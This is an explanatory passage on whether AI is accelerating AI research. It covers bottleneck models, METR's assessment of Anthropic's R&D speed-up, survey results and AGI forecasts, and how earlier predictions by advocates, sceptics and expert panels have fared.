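The second row of the table corresponds to Amdahl's law. Slow work puts a ceiling on the total speedup only when σ is below 1, and that ceiling holds however fast the rest becomes. People who agree about how clever the models will be can still disagree roughly tenfold about how much the models would achieve, if they assume different values of σ. A chemist who can simulate a reaction instead of running it is in one of the lower rows, and a doctor who has to wait five years to see whether patients survive is near the top.

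Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find the easiest ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, 100 times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress. Copies of one model would probably duplicate more work than people do, because they are so alike. Making each researcher think faster avoids this duplication, because a single researcher knows what she has already tried.

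Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect AI's largest effects to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, developers have to learn slowly from real use. They also doubt that more AI research means proportionally more progress. The number of papers has grown exponentially, but researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades.

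The slow growth in the share of American firms that use AI fits their account of adoption. But it is less useful for predicting how fast a laboratory could make discoveries if it already had the models, money and permission to experiment, because a company can cut its own approval process much more easily than a whole economy can reorganise.

### Ways round the bottlenecks

Amodei accepts that the outside world would hold the geniuses back at first, but argues that over time they would find ways round most of the limits. They might develop cell-culture tests to replace animal experiments, build instruments to collect missing data, or improve the clinical trial system. In terms of Amdahl's law, the slow 20% could shrink because the geniuses would spend some of their effort on reducing it.

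AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, often makes it unnecessary to determine a shape in the laboratory, which could take months or years. But it learned from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had already determined in the laboratory. A field without decades of accumulated measurements can't use the same approach until someone has made the measurements.

Clinical trials are another example. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a benefit. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But using fewer patients would not shorten a trial of an anti-ageing drug unless researchers also found an early sign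 in the blood that reliably predicted how long people would live.

Better judgement can save more time than faster thinking. If a drug team tries three compounds in succession, and each needs three years of experiments and four months of thought, the project takes ten years. Thinking 100 times faster would shorten it to about nine years, but choosing the right compound first would shorten it to three years and four months. Amodei's prediction for biology therefore depends mainly on whether the geniuses would need fewer experiments. Nobody can measure that in advance, and the low success rate of drugs that experts considered promising suggests that choosing the right compounds is hard.

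### The feedback loop in AI research

AI experiments run on computers rather than on cells or patients, and they often give results within hours or days, so AI research may speed up earlier than biology. It also has a feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, in which a better model can help researchers build the next one, which then helps more. If human-level AI would take four more years without this speedup, doubling the pace of progress would cut that to two.

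Whether the loop's gains keep growing depends on how much of each improvement carries over to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this with elasticities, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop shows whether a gain grows or fades. If the product is 0.5, a 10% gain leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and the gains add up to 20%. If it is 1.2, a 10% gain leads to a further 12%, then 14.4%, and the gains keep growing. The researchers roughly estimated in September that the loops were too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening. They also allow that AI may get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work.

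The main dispute is about how much compute would limit the speedup. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, including large and expensive ones, and the agents that help them also need chips. Linch points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have finished the atomic bomb in half the time, because factories still had to produce the uranium and plutonium.

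But a researcher with better judgement can get more out of the same chips. She can test an idea on a small model first, stop a failing run early, and catch a bug before it wastes a week of computing. A discovery that halves the computing needed for training also lets her run twice as many later experiments. The argument about drug compounds is the same, except that an AI company can find out within months whether its researchers need fewer experiments.

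### What the companies report about themselves

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that, by his own estimate, coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law.

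In September Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. If the work led by Claude took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

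OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim, too, relied on the company's own measurement, and people had to step in during many of the longer tasks.

In its November survey, OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are as useful as ten without, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. At the 90th percentile, a researcher's daily use of agents more than doubled in a month, to $23,000 at list prices. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because a researcher can spend a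 great deal on experiments that lead nowhere.

An outside test in July was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, though they suggest that agents in the summer of 2026 could run experiments but not produce research that specialists found convincing.

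Naam concluded in September that success on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat, but the company's figures up to October no longer support that. He wrote in November that he used little or no data from Anthropic because it hadn't released any as detailed as OpenAI's. His criticism therefore has little bearing on the most important measurement so far, which comes from inside Anthropic.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

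From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They looked at test scores for unreleased models as well as public ones. METR's best estimate is that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

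A one-off jump at Claude Mythos could have explained the scores of Anthropic's released models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the jump alone can't explain the scores once the newer internal models are included.

The result still depends on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore reflect an unusually slow start. Most tasks in the index also have clear answers, so it leaves out much of a scientist's work.

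METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders are least able to check this attribution because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing.

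METR also found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for experiments that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It is not confident about this. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, according to its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported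 no sustained doubling, and Mowshowitz gives its estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These estimates are too uncertain to clearly distinguish a speed-up just under two from one of about two, although only the latter triggers new precautions.

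### How much further the speed-up could go

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The polls were informal, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial had believed AI made them faster when it actually made them slower. The question is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, under which the company would be just as happy without AI if its employees could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The article considered a gain that large very unlikely in spring 2026.

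Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar number by a different argument. Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute is growing no faster than before, doubling the overall pace of progress means tripling the contribution from algorithms. She allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms requires both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the new pace, which brings her estimate to about ten times as fast.

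The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are very uncertain and Cotra's depends on METR's estimate being right. OpenAI's researchers used different agents and answered a different question, and their answer implies 1.7.

Amdahl's law fits Anthropic's figures equally well. If employees are 12 times as fast and progress is twice as fast, about 45% of the process hasn't sped up at all, perhaps because people are waiting for training runs. The two explanations lead to very different expectations for the next generation of models:

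| Speed-up of the researchers | Progress if 45% of the process stays fixed | Progress on Cotra's assumptions, before ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 2.0 times the old pace | 2.2 times |
| 50-fold | 2.1 times | 4.0 times |
| 200-fold | 2.2 times | 7.6 times |

In the middle column, the country of geniuses would improve its own successors hardly faster than Anthropic's staff do now, while in the right-hand column it would make almost eight years of progress in one. The truth may lie between the two, because better researchers can avoid some of the waiting but not all of it. A pace that stays near two while the models get much better at research would be evidence for the middle column. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further, but outsiders can't tell how strong those signs are without the redacted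 evidence.

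## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts fared

Surveys about AI show how far Amodei's expectations are from those of people who don't run AI companies, though few respondents have seen Anthropic's internal evidence. Advocates, sceptics and expert panels have also made predictions, some of which outsiders can now check.

### Surveys on whether scaling is enough

Sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

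Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. They chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, and people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to take part.

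Fortune (2025) took the result as support for LeCun's view of language models. But the question covered all current approaches, arguably including LeCun's own alternative, so the answers support his doubts about language models but not his proposed replacement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes doubt that more computing power will keep bringing gains from doubt that those gains would ever amount to general intelligence. The question didn't separate the two, so someone who expected developers to run out of text and someone who thought language models were the wrong kind of system would both have answered "unlikely".

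It is also unclear what respondents counted as "current". AAAI's panel worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when OpenAI and DeepSeek released their first reasoning models. A respondent who was thinking of larger pretraining runs may have been right about those, but that answer may not apply to the systems of 2026.

The most similar later question comes from a survey of 103 AI paper authors that the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. This doesn't show that doubt fell from 76% to 52%, because the two surveys reached different people, and someone who told Cybernews that current methods "might" be enough could easily have chosen "unlikely" on AAAI's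 scale. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is also about ten points in either direction.

Some researchers who think AGI requires a breakthrough don't expect a long wait. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said a breakthrough was necessary and 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views. AAAI's result is therefore poor evidence that AGI is far away, even if its respondents are right about scaling.

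### What has to happen by the forecast date

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines by what an AI company would be willing to give up. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has an easier and a harder AGI question. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, gives his personal estimates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

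The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 researchers. Those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less.

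| Forecaster, and when they answered | What has to happen | Date with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, none of which needs a robot | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
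| Alexander, undated | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that an affordable AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every desk job | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

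The panel's date of 2050 needs adjusting before it can be compared with the others, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then about 60%. Interpolating between the two dates gives a 50% chance by around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

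The two AI Impacts dates show how much wording can matter. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, because occupations are made of tasks. Yet the survey's date for occupations is 56 years later, a larger gap than the one between Kokotajlo's forecast and the expert panel's. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large. People may picture nurses and judges when asked about occupations, but something more like an exam when asked about tasks.

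Alexander separates what AI could do from what people use it for. He thinks there is an even chance that AI would take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to doing half of them. Defining AGI by its use in the economy would move his date for it from 2034 to the mid-2040s without changing his beliefs about the technology.

Experts who use the same definition of AGI still disagree about when it will arrive. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all questions, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed with each other, their forecasts would therefore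 still cover a wide range of dates.

Most of the gap between Amodei and the panel also comes from different beliefs rather than different definitions. He told Patel that it was "crazy to say that this won't happen by 2035", and put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. The experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Their definition covers more kinds of work than his, but he expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, so he would presumably expect it to meet their definition early too.

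The forecasts of Amodei and the AI Futures Project are much closer to each other. In February 2026, Amodei expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years, or by early 2028. Kokotajlo had just moved his even-odds date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened slightly again.

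### How the advocates' forecasts have fared

To compare forecasts fairly, we have to judge each one by its original wording. If the author named no company or country, one favourable example doesn't make the forecast true. If the forecast had no test or deadline, we can't say whether it came true, even if one side finds the answer obvious.

In August 2023 Amodei told Patel that in two or three years a model could seem "basically like a generally well educated human", even after an hour or so of conversation. That period ended in August 2026, and the forecast seems to have come true for ordinary conversation in text. The models' lack of lasting memory would hardly matter over an hour, because an hour of speech is about 9,000 words, which easily fits in a modern context window. But Amodei specified no test, and a questioner who knew the models' weaknesses might still have exposed them within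 the hour. He also said only that this "could" happen, so failure would not have proved him wrong.

His forecast about programming was firmer. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it within twelve. The first deadline was therefore September 2025. In February 2026, he told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also said he had made it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven months. His dating would move the first deadline to November or December 2025.

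The forecast was wrong as worded, because it was not limited to certain places. It may not have come true even at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. "More than 80%" could include 90%, and a model may write many lines that engineers never merge, so Amodei may have been right about his own company. He was certainly right about the direction, since the same article says that Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

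Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". Amodei's 2024 statement was weaker and would be hard to prove wrong, because it said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. The period Anthropic forecast has begun and will run until roughly the end of March 2027. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI still could not build its own successor without people, so the forecast looks likely to fail. Judging it will be difficult mainly because some of the six properties of powerful AI are vague enough for the company to claim a partial success.

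Amodei has also been too cautious. In February he told Patel he guessed that Anthropic's revenue growth, then about tenfold a year, "bends somewhat this year". If the July figure that Reuters reported is right, annualized revenue instead rose about 4.6-fold in roughly half a year. Tenfold annual growth would have produced only a threefold rise in that time. Growth may have slowed since.

Nobody can score the main dates in *AI 2027* yet. Its co-author Eli Lifland explains in an interview on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so they meant it as a plausible central case, not an extreme one. Kokotajlo no longer expects events to keep to that schedule. The scenario has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, but he now gives even odds that the automated coder, an earlier stage, will arrive by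 mid-2028.

### How the sceptics' forecasts have fared

LeCun made one of the clearest sceptical predictions in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun said that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things only a year after the interview.

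LeCun's prediction failed as plainly as Amodei's about code. He had claimed that text lacked this kind of knowledge altogether. Models may have answered his example correctly because it had become famous and they had read about it, but they can also answer variations that probably nobody has written down. They might still be bad at predicting physical events in detail, as he argues today, but his example did not show that.

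LeCun's broader claim, which Fortune quotes from early 2025, is that "just scaling up LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. It is hard to see what would refute this, because if a company built human-level AI from a language model, LeCun could point to any new method it had used and say it had done more than "just" scale. He has also set no date after which advocates of scaling would have to concede if no company had succeeded.

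Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. If the title meant that progress was about to stop, it was wrong. On METR's measure, the length of software task that models complete half the time has since grown from about 30 seconds to about a working week. Marcus argued in the essay that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture genuine comprehension. Models may still lack it, but he gave no test for it, so this narrower claim remains unresolved.

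In November 2024 he wrote that language models had "reached a point of diminishing returns". This was a fair description of pretraining at the time, when OpenAI's loss was hardly falling. But models were already improving quickly through reinforcement learning, and in 2026 the loss began to fall steeply again. His statement misled anyone who took it to mean that models would stop getting much better. It remains true in the sense that each gain takes more resources than the last, but that was also true during the years of rapid progress.

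Marcus has made better predictions than these, in the sense that other people can check them. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and accurately explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
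- convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check

Marcus would have conceded if AI managed three of the tasks. The Lean proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that the last task is within reach, although the word "arbitrary" sets a high bar. The cooking task looks like Marcus's safest, since LeCun said in July 2026 that there were still no domestic robots.

### How the expert panels' forecasts have fared

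In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. Participants last updated their forecasts that October, a month before ChatGPT came out. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts on the subject gave it 8.6%.

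Researchers often score such forecasts with the Brier score, which for a single event is

(p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. It would be more worrying if panels kept erring in the same direction.

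Later forecasts by the institute's expert panel suggest that they do. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The Clay Institute hasn't accepted the proof, but the question as reported requires only a solution. The experts were right to think this more likely than not, but they expected it much later. If they had spread the 60% evenly over fifteen years, only about 5% would have fallen before the end of November 2026, and they probably thought the later years more likely than the first.

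In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's November update very probably puts the 80% horizon past both forecasts. It estimated GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at most a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the same proportion would give Astra an 80% horizon of about eight hours. The median expert expected eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. However, METR had changed its tasks by November, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the forecasts.

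In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's date for AGI isn't necessarily decades too late, because an expert can be wrong about how fast test scores will rise but right that AI systems with high scores won't soon be able to do whole jobs. OpenAI's experience with its own research agents gives some support to that view. But experts who have repeatedly underestimated progress on tests of both mathematics and software should be less confident in the later dates they predict.

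The experts have changed their overall expectations only slightly. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

AI Impacts' dates have moved much more. Portfolio reports that researchers' forecast was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. 80,000 Hours found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, but considered none of the groups especially reliable.

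When forecasts keep moving in one direction, forecasters may be reacting too slowly, because people who could foresee their next revision should already have made it. The evidence is limited here, since 12 of the 19 years came from a single revision after ChatGPT appeared. Still, the researchers gave the 2042 date before AI reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard, and they would probably give an earlier one now.
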